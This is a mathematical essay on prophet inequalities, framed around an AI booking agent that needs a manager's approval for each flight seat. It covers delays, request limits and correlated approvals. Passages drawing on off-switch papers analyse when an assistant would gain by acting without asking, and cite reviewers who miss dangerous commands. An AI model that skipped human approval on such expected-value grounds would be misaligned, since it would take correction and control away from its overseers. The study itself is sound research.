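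An agent with a record of past trips can estimate $g$ directly by averaging how good similar-looking approved seats turned out to be. It shouldn't correct this average for seats the manager refused, because $g$ also excludes them. But the estimate becomes outdated if a new manager takes over or the current one changes her standards.

### The guarantee when quality stays hidden

When the agent decides whether to submit seat $i$, it knows $S_i$ and the history of the search, but the history carries no information about this seat. On average, it therefore earns the same as if every approved seat paid exactly $g(S_i)$. We can put $g(S_i)$ in place of $X_i$ in the proof above, and the agent secures at least

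$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,E\big[\max_i A_i\, g(S_i)\big]$$

by submitting each seat for which $g(S_i)$ is at least this amount. The seats must still be independent of one another, and $g$ must not be negative.

The prophet in this guarantee foresees every estimate and every answer, but not the true values. In the example with the misled manager, the prophet takes the impressive seat on the 70% of evenings when she would approve it and the €300 seat otherwise, for an average of €340. The threshold is €170, so the agent takes the €300 seat and gets 88% of the prophet's average.

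Assaf and colleagues proved the general result behind this in 1998. Their chooser, like the employer with the typists' test scores, sees only a signal $Z_i$ of the hidden value $X_i$, and the two may have any known joint distribution. They replace each hidden value with its average given the signal, $W_i = E[X_i \mid Z_i]$, and show that every prophet inequality for independent values then holds for the $W_i$. These include the guarantee of one half, the better guarantee for candidates with the same distribution, and the bound that puts the chooser at most a quarter of the range of values below the prophet. A fixed threshold on the $W_i$ is enough to guarantee one half.

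The theorem allows a signal with several parts, so it also applies to approvals. Let the hidden payoff be $A_iV_i$, and let the signal consist of the estimate $S_i$ and the manager's answer $A_i$. The average payoff given the signal is then $A_i\,g(S_i)$. A chooser with this signal knows the manager's answer before submitting. The flight agent doesn't, but it does equally well because an agent with a fixed threshold doesn't need to know the answer in advance.

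As with the typists, no such guarantee can hold against someone who knows the true values. Suppose $n$ seats look alike, each is independently worth $n$ with probability $1/n$ and otherwise nothing, and the manager approves everything. The agent averages 1 whichever seat it takes. Someone who knows the true values gets $n$ whenever at least one seat is worth $n$, and so averages about $0.63\,n$ when $n$ is large.

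A discerning manager can make up for what the agent can't see. Suppose twenty seats look alike to the agent, each is worth €2,000 with probability 5% and otherwise nothing, and the manager approves any one that is worth €2,000. The agent submits them in turn until she approves one.

| Worthless seats that the manager approves | Agent's average |
|---|---|
| None | €1,283 |
| One in ten | €660 |
| Half | €190 |
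| All | €100 |

With a manager who makes no mistakes, the agent does as well as a chooser who knows every true value. But worthless seats far outnumber good ones, so if she approves just one in ten of the worthless ones, the average falls by almost half. In all four rows the agent gets 100% of what its own prophet would get, because that prophet can't tell the seats apart either. The company therefore can't use the guarantee to judge whether its manager is any good.

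Azize, Molina and colleagues (2026), in *Prophet Inequalities under Local Differential Privacy*, found the same effect when they blurred the values on purpose. They study choosers who see only randomized reports, perhaps because job applicants don't want to reveal their exact scores. The best rule needs only a yes or no for each candidate on whether the value beats the expected result of carrying on. If each answer has a one-in-ten chance of being flipped, the guarantee is 32% for 20 candidates and 8% for 100, compared with a chooser who sees the true values as they arrive. But compared with a prophet who also has to rely on blurred reports, the guarantee is 56%, which is higher than the classical half. This second guarantee reaches 100% if the reports carry no information, because the chooser and the prophet can then only pick the candidate with the highest average value.

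To compete with a prophet who knows the true values, the agent needs a way to work them out. Kim and Perchet (2026), in *Learning in Prophet Inequalities with Noisy Observations*, show that without one, the chooser's share can fall to zero as the number of candidates grows, even if the candidates all have the same known distribution. They then assume that each value is a weighted sum of features that the chooser can see, with unknown weights. The chooser spends the first part of the search estimating the weights. It then calculates a cautious lower estimate of each candidate's value and accepts the first candidate whose estimate reaches a threshold. When all candidates have the same distribution, the chooser gets about 63% of the true prophet's average in a long search, provided that average doesn't shrink too fast as the search gets longer. The method works because the features determine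 the value completely, so it wouldn't help with a strike that none of the listed features reflects.

### Harmful actions

At the start we counted any seat that would leave the company worse off as zero, because the agent would never submit it. But an agent that sees only an estimate of a seat's value may submit one that looks fine and strands the engineer halfway.

The theorem still applies when individual values are negative, because only the averages have to be non-negative, as Assaf and colleagues point out for their version. If $g(S_i)$ itself is negative, the agent skips the seat, and we count the seat as zero for both the agent and the prophet.

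A manager who recognises harm is especially useful here. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot with one possible action, whose value $U$ to a human may be negative. The robot can act, switch itself off for a value of zero, or propose the action and let the human decide. If the human approves with a fixed probability $p$ whatever the action is worth, proposing yields $pU$ on average, which is never better than the better of acting and switching off. If the human approves exactly when $U$ is at least zero, proposing yields $U$ when $U$ is positive and zero otherwise, so the robot can't do better than to propose.

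*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example from Stuart Russell. An assistant is considering an expensive hotel for its user, and the hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks first and she answers correctly, she approves 60% of the time, and an approved booking is worth 30 on average. Asking is therefore worth 18 on average.

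But the advantage can be small. If the value lies between −10 and 90, booking without asking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. Neth then supposes that the user's answer has a small probability of being wrong, because the assistant mishears her or she misjudges what she wants. If the error rate is above about 1.2%, booking without asking is better on average. The flight agent doesn't have that option, since the company requires approval. It also loses less from a mistaken refusal, because it can go on to the next seat.

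Much depends on whether the manager's mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a human who approves an action of value $U$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-U/\beta}},$$

where a larger $\beta$ means more mistakes. With $\beta$ at €1,000, this human approves an action that would cost €200 about 45% of the time, but one that would cost €5,000 only 0.7% of the time. We can calculate from the formula that the average loss from submitting a harmful action never exceeds about $0.28\,\beta$, here €280, however large the potential damage.

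That limit disappears when the reviewer can't see the harm, because she is then as likely to approve a disastrous action as a slightly harmful one. The limit is also doubtful when the harm is visible, because the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment let through most of the clearly dangerous commands.

Even if the agent knows all the odds, the guarantee doesn't limit the chance of an accident. The hidden flaw in the earlier example costs €5,000 and affects one seat in twenty, so if the manager can't see it, a €600 seat is worth €350 on average. A seat with a one in 20,000 chance of a €5 million flaw is also worth €350 on average, so the theorem treats the two alike. Over a hundred bookings, the first kind of seat is almost certain to cause at least one accident. The second has only a 0.5% chance of causing one, but that accident might bankrupt the company.

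The chance of harm on a single evening can be arbitrarily high. For example, a seat that loses €100 on 99 evenings out of 100 and gains €10,000 on the remaining evening is worth €1 on average. If no other seat comes up, an agent that submits it does exactly as well as its prophet.

A company that wants to limit accidents can also set a maximum acceptable chance of harm before the search, say 1%, and count any seat that would exceed it if approved as worth zero. The agent books at most one seat per evening, so the chance of an accident that evening is at most 1%. The theorem applies to the remaining seats, and the agent secures half of what a prophet under the same limit would get.

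Whether this rule lets the agent submit a seat depends on how many flaws the manager catches. Suppose she approves every sound seat. If she catches no flaws, the €600 seat has a 5% chance of harm, so the agent has to skip it. If she catches 13.6% of them, the rate at which Anthropic's testers stopped dangerous commands, the chance of harm after approval is still 4.3%. She would have to catch about 81% before the agent could submit the seat. If the alternative is a safe seat worth €300 and she catches no flaws, the rule costs the company €50 an evening on average.

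## What if one decision says something about the next?

The guarantee of one half requires the seats to be independent of one another. This is a strong assumption when one manager answers every request and one airline may release several of the seats. For example, a refusal at eight o'clock can easily change the chance of approval at nine.

If the seats are related, the multiplication step in the classical proof can overstate what the agent earns. Some kinds of dependence leave the guarantee of a half intact, while others reduce it to almost nothing.

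### A manager who refuses everything on some evenings

Suppose the travel budget may already be spent when the evening starts. With probability $r$ there is money left and the manager decides on each seat independently, as before; otherwise she refuses every seat.

Her answers are now strongly related, so after three refusals the agent has reason to suspect that the money is gone. But it should still behave as if there is money left, because if there is none, it gets nothing whatever it does.

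Let $M_{\text{open}}$ be the prophet's average on evenings with money left. On the other evenings the prophet gets nothing either, so its overall average is $M = r\,M_{\text{open}}$. An agent with the threshold $M_{\text{open}}/2$ therefore earns

$$E[\text{agent's value}] = r\,E[\text{agent's value} \mid \text{open}] \;\ge\; r\,\tfrac{1}{2}M_{\text{open}} = \tfrac{1}{2}M.$$

This works as long as fruitless requests carry no penalty and the agent calculates its threshold from the open evenings only. In the earlier example, a certain €100 seat is followed by one that is worth €1,200 one time in ten. Suppose the budget is already spent on half of all evenings. On open evenings the prophet averages €210, so the threshold is €105. The agent waits for the second seat and averages €60 over all evenings, or 57% of the prophet's €105. If it set its threshold at half of the overall average, or €52.50,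 it would submit the first seat and average €50, which is just under half of the prophet's average. It would also submit the first seat if it treated each answer as a separate coin flip.

### When a poor seat is good news

Dependence can also help the agent. Suppose an airline will release one seat worth €400 and one worth €100 tonight, in random order. The agent always gets the €400 seat, because it can wait for the second seat if the first is worth €100. If each seat were independently worth €400 or €100 with equal chances, the agent would average only €325.

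Rinott and Samuel-Cahn proved a general version of this in 1987. When values are negatively dependent, which roughly means that low values make high ones elsewhere more likely, the best rule earns at least as much as it would if the values were independent and each kept its own distribution. Immorlica, Singla and Waggoner (2020) report in *Prophet Inequalities with Linear Correlations and Augmentations* that a fixed threshold still secures half of the prophet's average under a common form of negative dependence. The agent is still searching because the earlier seats fell short, which now makes the current seat better on average. The multiplication in the proof therefore understates what the agent earns.

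The result also covers a manager who would approve exactly two of tonight's five seats, picked at random, because each refusal makes the next approval more likely.

### A manager who may stop listening

Now suppose other departments are spending the same budget, and it runs out during the evening. The manager approves every request before it runs out and refuses every request afterwards, and the agent doesn't know when that will happen. Martinez and colleagues use an example like this, adapted from Hill and Kertz, to show that related approvals can eliminate the guarantee.

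Let $p$ be the chance that the manager would approve the next seat, given that she would approve the current one. She is certain to approve the first seat, so she would approve candidate $i$ with probability $p^{i-1}$. The values are fixed and rise just as fast as the odds of approval fall:

$$X_i = p^{-(i-1)}.$$

If the agent submits candidate $i$ first, it gets $p^{-(i-1)}$ with probability $p^{i-1}$. Otherwise it gets nothing, because if the manager refuses, she will refuse everything else too. The agent therefore averages 1 whichever candidate it submits first. A preview of her answers wouldn't help either, because if she is still approving, the next candidate is worth $1/p$ times as much as the current one but is available only with probability $p$.

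The prophet takes the last seat before the cut-off. The cut-off comes right after candidate $j$ with probability $p^{j-1} - p^j$, or never with probability $p^{n-1}$, so the prophet averages

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n-1} (p^{j-1} - p^j)\,p^{-(j-1)} + p^{n-1}\,p^{-(n-1)} = 1 + (n-1)(1-p).$$

With $p = 1/2$ and eleven seats, the values double from €1 to €1,024:

| Seat | Value | Chance that she would approve it | Chance that it is the last she would approve | Contribution to the prophet's average |
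|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €1 | 1 | 1/2 | €0.50 |
| 2 | €2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | €0.50 |
| 3 | €4 | 1/4 | 1/8 | €0.50 |
| … | … | … | … | … |
| 10 | €512 | 1/512 | 1/1,024 | €0.50 |
| 11 | €1,024 | 1/1,024 | 1/1,024 | €1.00 |

The prophet averages €6 and the agent €1, so the agent gets a sixth of the prophet's average. If $p$ is 1/100 instead, the prophet averages €10.90 and the agent's share is close to one eleventh. As $p$ shrinks, the share approaches $1/n$.

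The usual threshold would be €3, half of €6, so the agent would submit the €4 seat first. If the manager refused it, she would refuse the later seats too. On evenings when she would approve the €512 seat, she would also approve the €4 seat, and the search would end there.

If she approved each seat with the same probability as in the table but decided on each one independently, the best rule would average about €6.59, or 70% of the prophet's €9.40. A company that records only how often she approves each seat can't tell whether her decisions are independent.

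The guarantee is at least $1/n$ under any form of dependence. The agent can pick the seat with the highest average approved value in advance and submit only that one. The prophet's result never exceeds the sum of the approved values, so the best single seat averages at least $1/n$ of the prophet's average. Bayrak and colleagues prove the same bound by letting the agent copy each of the prophet's choices $1/n$ as often, which never uses more than its one choice.

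The example is extreme because the seats' values have to rise as fast as their chances of approval fall. If all eleven seats were worth the same, the agent would submit the first one and match the prophet. With $p = 0.9$, each seat is worth about 11% more than the one before, and the agent gets half as much as the prophet.

If the manager knows when the money will run out, she could also solve the problem by telling the agent at the start of the evening. The agent would then submit the last seat before that moment and average €6 instead of €1. The problem is different if the agent's own requests wear the manager out, because the agent could delay the cut-off by asking less often.

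### A manager of unknown type

The agent may not know its manager's cut-off. More generally, suppose the manager is one of $K$ types, and type $k$ has probability $\pi_k$. The agent knows these probabilities and how each type decides, but not which type she is. Given the type, all values and approvals are independent.

Let $M_k$ be the prophet's average with type $k$, so that its overall average is $M = \sum_k \pi_k M_k$. The agent finds the type $h$ that contributes most to this sum and uses the threshold $M_h/2$ all evening, as if it knew that type $h$ was on duty. The largest of $K$ contributions is at least $M/K$, so even if the agent earns nothing with any other type,

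$$E[\text{agent's value}] \;\ge\; \pi_h\,\frac{M_h}{2} \;\ge\; \frac{M}{2K}.$$

A type doesn't count towards $K$ if even the prophet gets nothing with it, so the guarantee is still one half for the manager who refuses everything on some evenings.

The cut-off example shows that this rule is close to the best. Each possible moment for the cut-off is a type, so $K$ seats give $K$ types, and the agent's share approaches $1/K$ as $p$ shrinks. With eleven types, the best guarantee is therefore between 1/22 and 1/11.

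AmaniHamedani and colleagues prove both bounds for a chooser who doesn't know which of $K$ "worlds" produces the values. In their worst case, the values themselves drop to zero at an unknown moment, and the chooser sees the drop only after the good candidates are gone.

The chooser can do better if all candidates within a world have the same distribution. It can then follow Smith's rule for offers that are always accepted, which uses about the first 37% of candidates only to set a bar. This guarantees $1/e$ (about 37%) of the prophet's average, however many worlds there are. The flight agent can do the same if it knows the manager's odds of approving each seat and only the state of the market is uncertain. It can't see which skipped seats she would have approved, but it can toss a coin for each one, weighted by her odds of approving it, and set its bar at the best seat that passes.

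#### Learning during the search

So far, the agent commits to one type and learns nothing along the way. The philosopher, the best policy without foresight, updates its beliefs after each observation. In one example from AmaniHamedani and colleagues, with three candidates and two possible worlds, a chooser who ignores earlier observations gets about 80% of the philosopher's average. In other examples, the share can be arbitrarily close to zero.

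The philosopher's policy is hard to compute because it depends on every possible history. AmaniHamedani and colleagues approximate it by starting from a simple rule that secures a share $\alpha$ of the prophet's average. The improved rule follows the simple one with some probability. Otherwise it keeps a running estimate of the best value in the whole sequence, given everything it has seen so far, and accepts the first candidate worth at least a randomly drawn fraction of that estimate. This secures

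$$\frac{1}{1 + \ln(1/\alpha)}$$

of the philosopher's average. They then tighten the estimate and repeat the step. With ten worlds, the simple rule starts at $\alpha = 1/20$, and the first four rounds raise the guaranteed share of the philosopher's average to 25%, 42%, 53% and 62%. Further rounds bring it as close to 100% as desired.

None of this brings the agent close to matching the prophet. In the example with eleven seats, the philosopher also averages €1, so even an agent that learns perfectly gets only a sixth of the prophet's average.

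Their chooser also has an advantage over the flight agent because it sees every observation, including the value of each candidate it rejects. The flight agent can find out whether the human approves an option only by asking, and a yes ends the search, so refusals are the only answers it can use in later decisions.

Suppose two managers share the evening shifts equally. One approves everything, and the other approves only direct flights. Three seats come up:

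| Seat | Route | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | with a connection | €10 |
| 2 | direct | €300 |
| 3 | with a connection | €500 |

The agent's best plan is to submit seat 2, which both managers approve, for €300. It could test the manager with seat 1, but if she approved it, the engineer would be stuck with a €10 seat, and the plan would average only €155. An agent with a preview would see her answer on seat 1 without submitting it. It would then wait for seat 3 if she accepts connections and take seat 2 if she doesn't, for an average of €400.

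The preview was worth nothing when approvals were independent, but here it is worth €100 an evening. Asking the manager at the start whether she accepts connections is worth the same amount. With only a few types, the agent can still find its best plan by working backwards, as long as it updates the probability of each type after each refusal. But the approximation by AmaniHamedani and colleagues doesn't directly cover answers that the agent has to ask for.

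### Values that share an unknown part

The values can also depend on one another. The value of arriving earlier depends on how urgent the work in Oslo is, which is the same for every seat. If the agent sees only each seat's total value, a high first value may mean that this seat is good or that every seat tonight will be good.

Correa, Fichtl and colleagues study this in their common-base model, where each value is a sum

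$$X_i = Z + U_i$$

of a shared part $Z$ and an individual part $U_i$. All the parts are independent and non-negative, and the chooser knows their distributions. A simple threshold secures a third of the prophet's average if the manager approves everything. Let $T$ be half the average of the largest $U_i$. On evenings when $Z$ is at least $T$, the agent takes the first seat and gets at least $Z$. On the others it gets at least $T$ on average. Altogether it averages at least

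$$E[\max(Z, T)] \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{3}E[Z] + \tfrac{2}{3}T = \tfrac{1}{3}\big(E[Z] + E[\max_i U_i]\big),$$

and the last bracket is the prophet's average.

The agent can do better by always taking the last seat if it has nothing yet, because that seat is worth at least $Z$. With a well-chosen threshold, this rule guarantees 41%. No rule of this form can guarantee 47.5%, and nobody knows whether a different kind of rule could guarantee 50%.

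When approval is uncertain, the agent can't rely on the last seat as a fallback, but it can still guarantee a third of the prophet's expected value if approvals are independent of the values and of one another. With probability 2/3, the agent uses half of $E[\max_i A_iU_i]$ as its threshold, and otherwise it submits every seat. Immorlica and colleagues show that this kind of threshold keeps its guarantee when something raises the values by unknown amounts, which isn't true of a median threshold. So using the threshold secures at least half of $E[\max_i A_iU_i]$, and submitting every seat gets at least $Z$ whenever the manager would approve any of them. The prophet's expected value is at most $E[\max_i A_iU_i]$ plus the expected amount from $Z$ when some seat would be approved, and the mixture secures at least a third of each.

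The outlook is much worse in the common-scale model, where the shared part multiplies the values:

$$X_i = Z \cdot U_i.$$

Here Correa, Fichtl and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee more than $1/n$. They spread $Z$ so widely that a value's size gives the chooser almost no information, and only the ratios between values are informative. Each $U_i$ has a small chance of hitting a huge top value. Otherwise it takes a smaller value, and these smaller values get closer to the top from one candidate to the next. Almost every candidate's value then looks enormous compared with the earlier ones, so the chooser can't tell when a $U_i$ has hit the top value.

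#### When the shared part is an error

In both models the shared part is real value, so the company receives it. If instead all the agent's estimates share one error, the company receives only the true values $U_i$.

An unknown percentage error is as bad as the common-scale model. If the agent has no idea how large the error is, only the ratios between its estimates are informative. Correa, Fichtl and colleagues prove their result by showing that a chooser who sees only ratios can't guarantee any fixed share of the largest $U_i$.

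However, this happens only when the error is very uncertain. Suppose the agent's estimates are all too high or too low by the same unknown percentage, which is at most 20%. If the agent sets its threshold at half of the prophet's true average, the lowest true value it accepts is between about 42% and 62.5% of that average. By the bound from the classical proof, the agent still gets at least 37.5% of the prophet's average.

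An error that adds the same unknown amount to every estimate does less damage, whatever the amount, because it cancels when the agent compares later seats with the first. Suppose the manager approves everything, and let $M'$ be the true average of the best seat after the first.

- If the first seat's true value averages at least $M'/6$, the agent takes it without looking at the estimate. This secures at least a seventh of the prophet's average.
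- Otherwise the first seat is worth at most $0.4M'$ on at least 58% of evenings. The agent skips it and takes the first later seat whose estimate is higher by at least $0.3M'$. On those evenings, its true minimum lies between $0.3M'$ and $0.7M'$, so it averages at least $0.3M'$. Over all evenings that comes to at least 15% of the prophet's average.

A company that can't remove a shared error should therefore worry most about mistakes of scale, such as a wrong exchange rate or a wrong hourly cost of delay.

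### When each seat depends on only a few others

The agent can also secure more than $1/n$ if each option depends on only a few others. Suppose twenty seats come up, four from each of five airlines. Seats from the same airline may be related in any way, but the airlines are independent of one another. The agent sorts the seats into four groups, each with one seat from every airline, and considers only the group with the highest prophet's average. That average is at least a quarter of the prophet's average for all twenty seats, and the seats in the group are independent, so an ordinary threshold secures half of it. The guarantee is therefore 1/8 instead of 1/20.

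Correa, Fichtl and colleagues use this idea to show that if each value depends on at most $\Delta$ others, the guarantee is of order $1/\Delta$. If all the estimates share an error, every value depends on all the others, so this bound is only of order $1/n$.

Ignoring some seats can be necessary even when the dependence is mild. Immorlica and colleagues describe an example in which a signal precedes every good seat. The first seat has a base value of €100 one time in 100, the second has a base value of €10,000 one time in 10,000, and so on. Each seat is also worth an extra 1% of the next seat's base value. A seat with a base value of €10,000 therefore always comes right after one worth at least €100.

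With ten seats, the prophet averages about €10, but an agent with a fixed minimum averages only about €1. If its minimum is €100, it takes the €100 seat and misses the €10,000 one. If it raises the minimum to €10,000, it takes the €10,000 seat and misses the €1 million one. An agent that considers only every second seat and takes the first of those worth anything averages about €5.

In their general model, each value is a weighted sum of independent features, such as how urgent the trip is or how reliable the airline is. The chooser knows the weights but sees only each value's total. The best guarantee is of order $1/s$, where $s$ is the largest number of features in any one value or the largest number of values that any one feature affects, whichever is smaller. If each value has one shared part and one individual part, $s$ is at most two, so the agent can secure a constant share even if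 the shared part counts for more in some seats than in others.

The values may also be independent in pairs but not all together. For example, a manager might decide on two seats by tossing a coin for each, and approve a third exactly when she would approve just one of the first two. Correa, Fichtl and colleagues report that in 2021 Caragiannis and colleagues proved a guarantee of about 41.4% for pairwise independent values. That guarantee doesn't cover an agent whose estimates share an error, since the error links every pair.

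A stopping rule can still guarantee a constant share of the prophet's expected value when each value depends on all the earlier ones. If every value equals the previous one plus an independent random step, and all the steps have the same known distribution, the best guarantee for an endless sequence is $1/e$ (about 37%), according to *Sample-Based Prophet Inequalities for Random Walks* (2026). For sequences of a fixed length, the best known guarantee is about 32%.

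## What if asking takes time, patience or money?

So far, the agent has lost nothing when the manager refused a request, because it could submit the next seat at once. But a manager may take half an hour to reply, tolerate only a few requests a night, or have more valuable things to do. She may also answer the fifth request differently from the first.

We again assume that the seats' values are independent of one another and of the manager's answers. Until we discuss fatigue, we also assume that her answers are independent of one another.

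### A manager who takes her time

In the full model of Martinez and colleagues, an agent that submits candidate $i$ misses the next $D_i$ candidates while it waits for an answer. If the answer is no, the search resumes at candidate $i + D_i + 1$. The delays $D_i$ are random, independent of everything else, and share a distribution with mean $d$. The prophet never misses candidates while waiting for a refusal, because it submits only a candidate that it knows the manager will approve.

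The agent can then secure

$$\frac{1}{d+2}$$

of the prophet's average, and no rule can guarantee more. The guarantee is 1/2 for $d = 0$, 1/3 for $d = 1$, 1/4 for $d = 2$ and 1/10 for $d = 8$.

The proof resembles the direct one for the best rule in the classical problem. Let $V_i$ be what the agent expects under its best rule when candidate $i$ is about to arrive, with $V_i = 0$ once the candidates have run out. Let $Z_i = E[V_{i+D_i+1}]$ be what it expects after a refusal. Then

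$$V_i = E\big[\max\big(V_{i+1},\; p_i X_i + (1-p_i) Z_i\big)\big].$$

The agent can always let a candidate go, so $V_i$ never increases as the evening goes on, and $Z_i$ is at most $V_{i+1}$. If we replace $V_{i+1}$ in the formula with the smaller $Z_i$, we get

$$V_i \;\ge\; Z_i + p_i E[(X_i - Z_i)^+] \;\ge\; Z_i + p_i E[(X_i - V_1)^+].$$

So the average approved excess of candidate $i$ over $V_1$ is at most $V_i - Z_i$, which is how far the agent's prospects fall between candidate $i$ and the end of the wait.

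Next we add up these falls over all candidates. The drop from $V_j$ to $V_{j+1}$ counts once for candidate $j$ itself and once for each earlier candidate whose wait would extend over $j$. If every wait lasts two seats, that makes three times. With random waits it is at most $1 + d$ times on average. All the drops together come to $V_1$, so

$$\sum_i (V_i - Z_i) \;\le\; (d+1)\,V_1.$$

Finally, the best approved value is at most $V_1$ plus the sum of all approved excesses over $V_1$. Therefore

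$$E[\max_i A_i X_i] \;\le\; V_1 + \sum_i p_i E[(X_i - V_1)^+] \;\le\; (d+2)\,V_1.$$

To see why no rule does better, suppose each request makes the agent miss the next two seats. The first seat is worth €1,000, and the manager is sure to approve it. The next thirty are worth €100,000 each, but she has only a one in a thousand chance of approving each one, so a request for one is worth €100 on average. The agent has time to request only ten of the thirty, and those ten requests together are worth just under €1,000 on average, so it can do no better than take the first seat. The prophet knows which of the thirty she would approve, so it takes one of those if there are any and the first seat otherwise. It averages about €3,930, and the agent gets 25.5% of that.

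In general, the safe candidate is worth $n/(d+1)$, and $n$ long shots follow, each worth 1 on average. The agent gets through about $n/(d+1)$ of them, while the prophet averages nearly $n + n/(d+1)$. Only the average wait matters. A manager who always makes the agent lose two seats is as bad in the worst case as one who usually answers at once but occasionally makes it lose twenty, if the average is also two.

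#### Candidates, not minutes

Here $d$ is the number of candidates lost while the manager decides. If she takes half an hour and a seat comes up every quarter of an hour, $d$ is about 2 and the guarantee is 25%. If seats come up only every five hours, $d$ is about 0.1 and the guarantee is 48%. An agent that can pause its search has $d = 0$ even if she takes a week. The agent that drafts compensation letters can do this, because it loses no drafts while she reads one.

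Only waits that end in a refusal count towards $d$, since an approval ends the search. If the manager approves quickly but takes longer to refuse, $d$ is the average number of seats lost per refusal. If each wait for an answer uses up one seat before midnight and three afterwards, the guarantee holds with $d = 3$.

#### What to submit when waiting is costly

When the manager answered at once, her chance of approving a seat didn't affect whether the agent should submit it. Now it does. Rearranging the formula for $V_i$ shows that the agent should submit candidate $i$ when

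$$X_i \;\ge\; V_{i+1} + \frac{1-p_i}{p_i}\,(V_{i+1} - Z_i).$$

In the earlier example, carrying on was worth €390, and a €400 seat was worth submitting even with a one in fifty chance of approval. If waiting for the manager's answer lowers the value of carrying on by €10, a seat with a one in fifty chance has to be worth at least €880 to justify submitting it. With even odds, a €400 seat is still worth submitting.

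A tool that predicts the manager's answers also becomes useful. An agent with perfect predictions would submit only a seat that she was going to approve, so it would never wait for a rejection and would regain the guarantee of one half. In the example with thirty long shots, it would skip the safe seat and average about €2,960, or 75% of the prophet's result.

Even with delays, the agent is still guaranteed at least half of what it would get as the value-aware chooser, who also has to wait for answers. To prove this, Martinez and colleagues replace each seat's value with the lowest value at which the agent would submit it, plus a rare, large bonus. The value-aware chooser gets at most the sum of what the two parts are worth separately, and the agent can always pursue the part that is worth more. In the example with thirty long shots, the values are fixed, so the agent does as well as the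 value-aware chooser, and its whole shortfall comes from not knowing the answers.

No one yet knows how much the agent can guarantee with delays if all the seats have the same distribution. Martinez and colleagues show that it can't guarantee more than $1/(d+1)$. This bound can't be the exact answer, because at $d = 0$ it gives 100%, while the true limit is about 74.5%.

### A limited number of requests

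Now suppose that the manager answers at once but will look at only $m$ requests an evening. If very many seats come up, each worth €100 and each with approval probability $p$, the prophet gets €100 almost every evening. The agent gets it only if one of its $m$ requests succeeds. No rule can therefore guarantee more than

$$1 - (1-p)^m$$

of the prophet's average, which is 41% for $p = 0.1$ and $m = 5$. At that approval rate, the manager would have to accept seven requests before this limit rose above one half.

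We get a matching kind of lower bound by letting the agent copy a share $\gamma$ of the prophet's choices, as in the classical problem. Let $p$ now be the lowest approval probability of any seat, and let $z_i(x)$ be the probability that the prophet takes candidate $i$ when its value is $x$. The agent plans to submit that candidate with overall probability $\gamma z_i(x)/p_i$. The manager approves with probability $p_i$, so the agent gets the candidate with probability $\gamma z_i(x)$. The agent's average value is therefore $\gamma$ times the prophet's.

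The plan works if the agent is free to submit with probability at least $\gamma$ whenever a candidate arrives. Two things can prevent it from submitting:

- The manager has already approved something. The prophet takes at most one candidate, so this has probability at most $\gamma$.
- The agent has used all $m$ requests. It makes at most $\gamma/p$ requests on average, so this has probability at most $\gamma/(pm)$.

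The agent is therefore free with probability at least $1 - \gamma - \gamma/(pm)$. Setting this equal to $\gamma$ gives a guarantee of

$$\gamma = \frac{pm}{1 + 2pm}.$$

The table shows where the best possible guarantee lies if the lowest approval probability is 0.1.

| Requests allowed | At least | At most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 10% |
| 5 | 25% | 41% |
| 20 | 40% | 50% |
| 100 | 48% | 50% |

The agent does better against a value-aware chooser who is also limited to $m$ requests. That chooser makes at most $m$ requests and gets at most one approval. If the agent copies a share $\gamma$ of those requests, the probability that it has run out of requests is at most $\gamma$, and so is the probability that it already has an approval. The agent is therefore free with probability at least $1 - 2\gamma$, so it can copy a third of the chooser's requests for any $m$.

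With a single request, the share rises to one half, because any approval uses up the request. This is a problem of partly hidden payoffs, like the one Assaf and colleagues studied, in which typists can't be dismissed. The agent should now multiply each seat's value by its chance of approval, which was a mistake when it could ask as often as it liked. As a last request, a €150 seat with a 90% chance of approval is worth €135, and a €400 seat with a 20% chance is worth €80. Against the prophet, however, a single request guarantees a share of no more than $p$.

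#### Limits in other problems

Several published results cover more complicated limits. *Prophet Inequalities and Online Contention Resolution for Matchoids* (MacRury, Nuti and Vondrák, 2026) considers a chooser who may take several candidates subject to $k$ overlapping limits. Each limit must be a matroid, a class that includes "at most five seats" and "at most one seat from each airline". The chooser is guaranteed $1/(k+1)$ of the prophet's average, which is a third for two limits. But this chooser sees what it will get from each candidate before taking it, so it never wastes a request on a refusal.

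The method in *Online Contention Resolution Schemes* (2015) does allow for refusals. It handles a limit on requests and another on approvals, even if an adversary picks the order. If both limits are matroids, its formula guarantees 4/27, or about 15%, of the value achieved by the best policy that also has to ask to find out whether an action will be approved. The flight agent's guarantee of a third is higher because its two limits are just caps on the number of requests and approvals.

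An agent that can choose whom to ask next does even better. Ma (2024), in *Randomized Rounding Approaches to Online Allocation, Sequencing, and Matching*, considers an employer with one position, a limited number of offers, and known odds that each applicant will accept. The employer can secure $1 - 1/e$, about 63%, of an upper bound on what any policy could earn. For an employer with several positions and a deadline, Raghavan, Purohit and Gollapudi (2019), in *Hiring Under Uncertainty*, guarantee half of the best achievable total if the employer makes offers one at a time. If the employer can make several at once, the guarantee is an eighth of the best total for that setting.

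Most work on limited patience assumes that the people who arrive have it, like the estate agent's clients who agree to only a few viewings. According to *Modern Primal-Dual Frameworks for Prior-Free Online Resource Allocation* (2026), the estate agent can secure half by doing the best it can for each client, without knowing anything about later ones. The travel manager also has limited patience, but she stays put while the seats come and go. *Attenuate Locally, Win Globally* (2018) introduced a model in which both sides have limited patience. If possible matches come up in random order, a rule in *Improved Online Contention Resolution for Matchings and Applications to the Gig Economy* (2022) tries each one with at least 39.5% of the probability that an ideal plan would give it. The figure is 42.6% if only one side has limited patience.

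### Paying for each request

The company could count the manager's time as a cost $c$ per request instead of limiting the number of requests. Suppose every seat is worth €100, she approves one request in ten, and each request costs €10. A request then brings in €10 on average and costs €10, so the agent's average net gain is zero whatever it does. If many seats come up, then on almost every evening the prophet finds one that she would approve, asks once, and nets €90.

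With a seat's value set to 1, this is the case $c = p$, in which the prophet nets nearly $1 - p$ and the agent nets zero. So the agent can't guarantee any positive share of the prophet's average. *Online Pandora's Boxes and Bandits* (Esfandiari, HajiAghayi and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar example with boxes that cost 1 to open and are equally likely to contain 2 or nothing.

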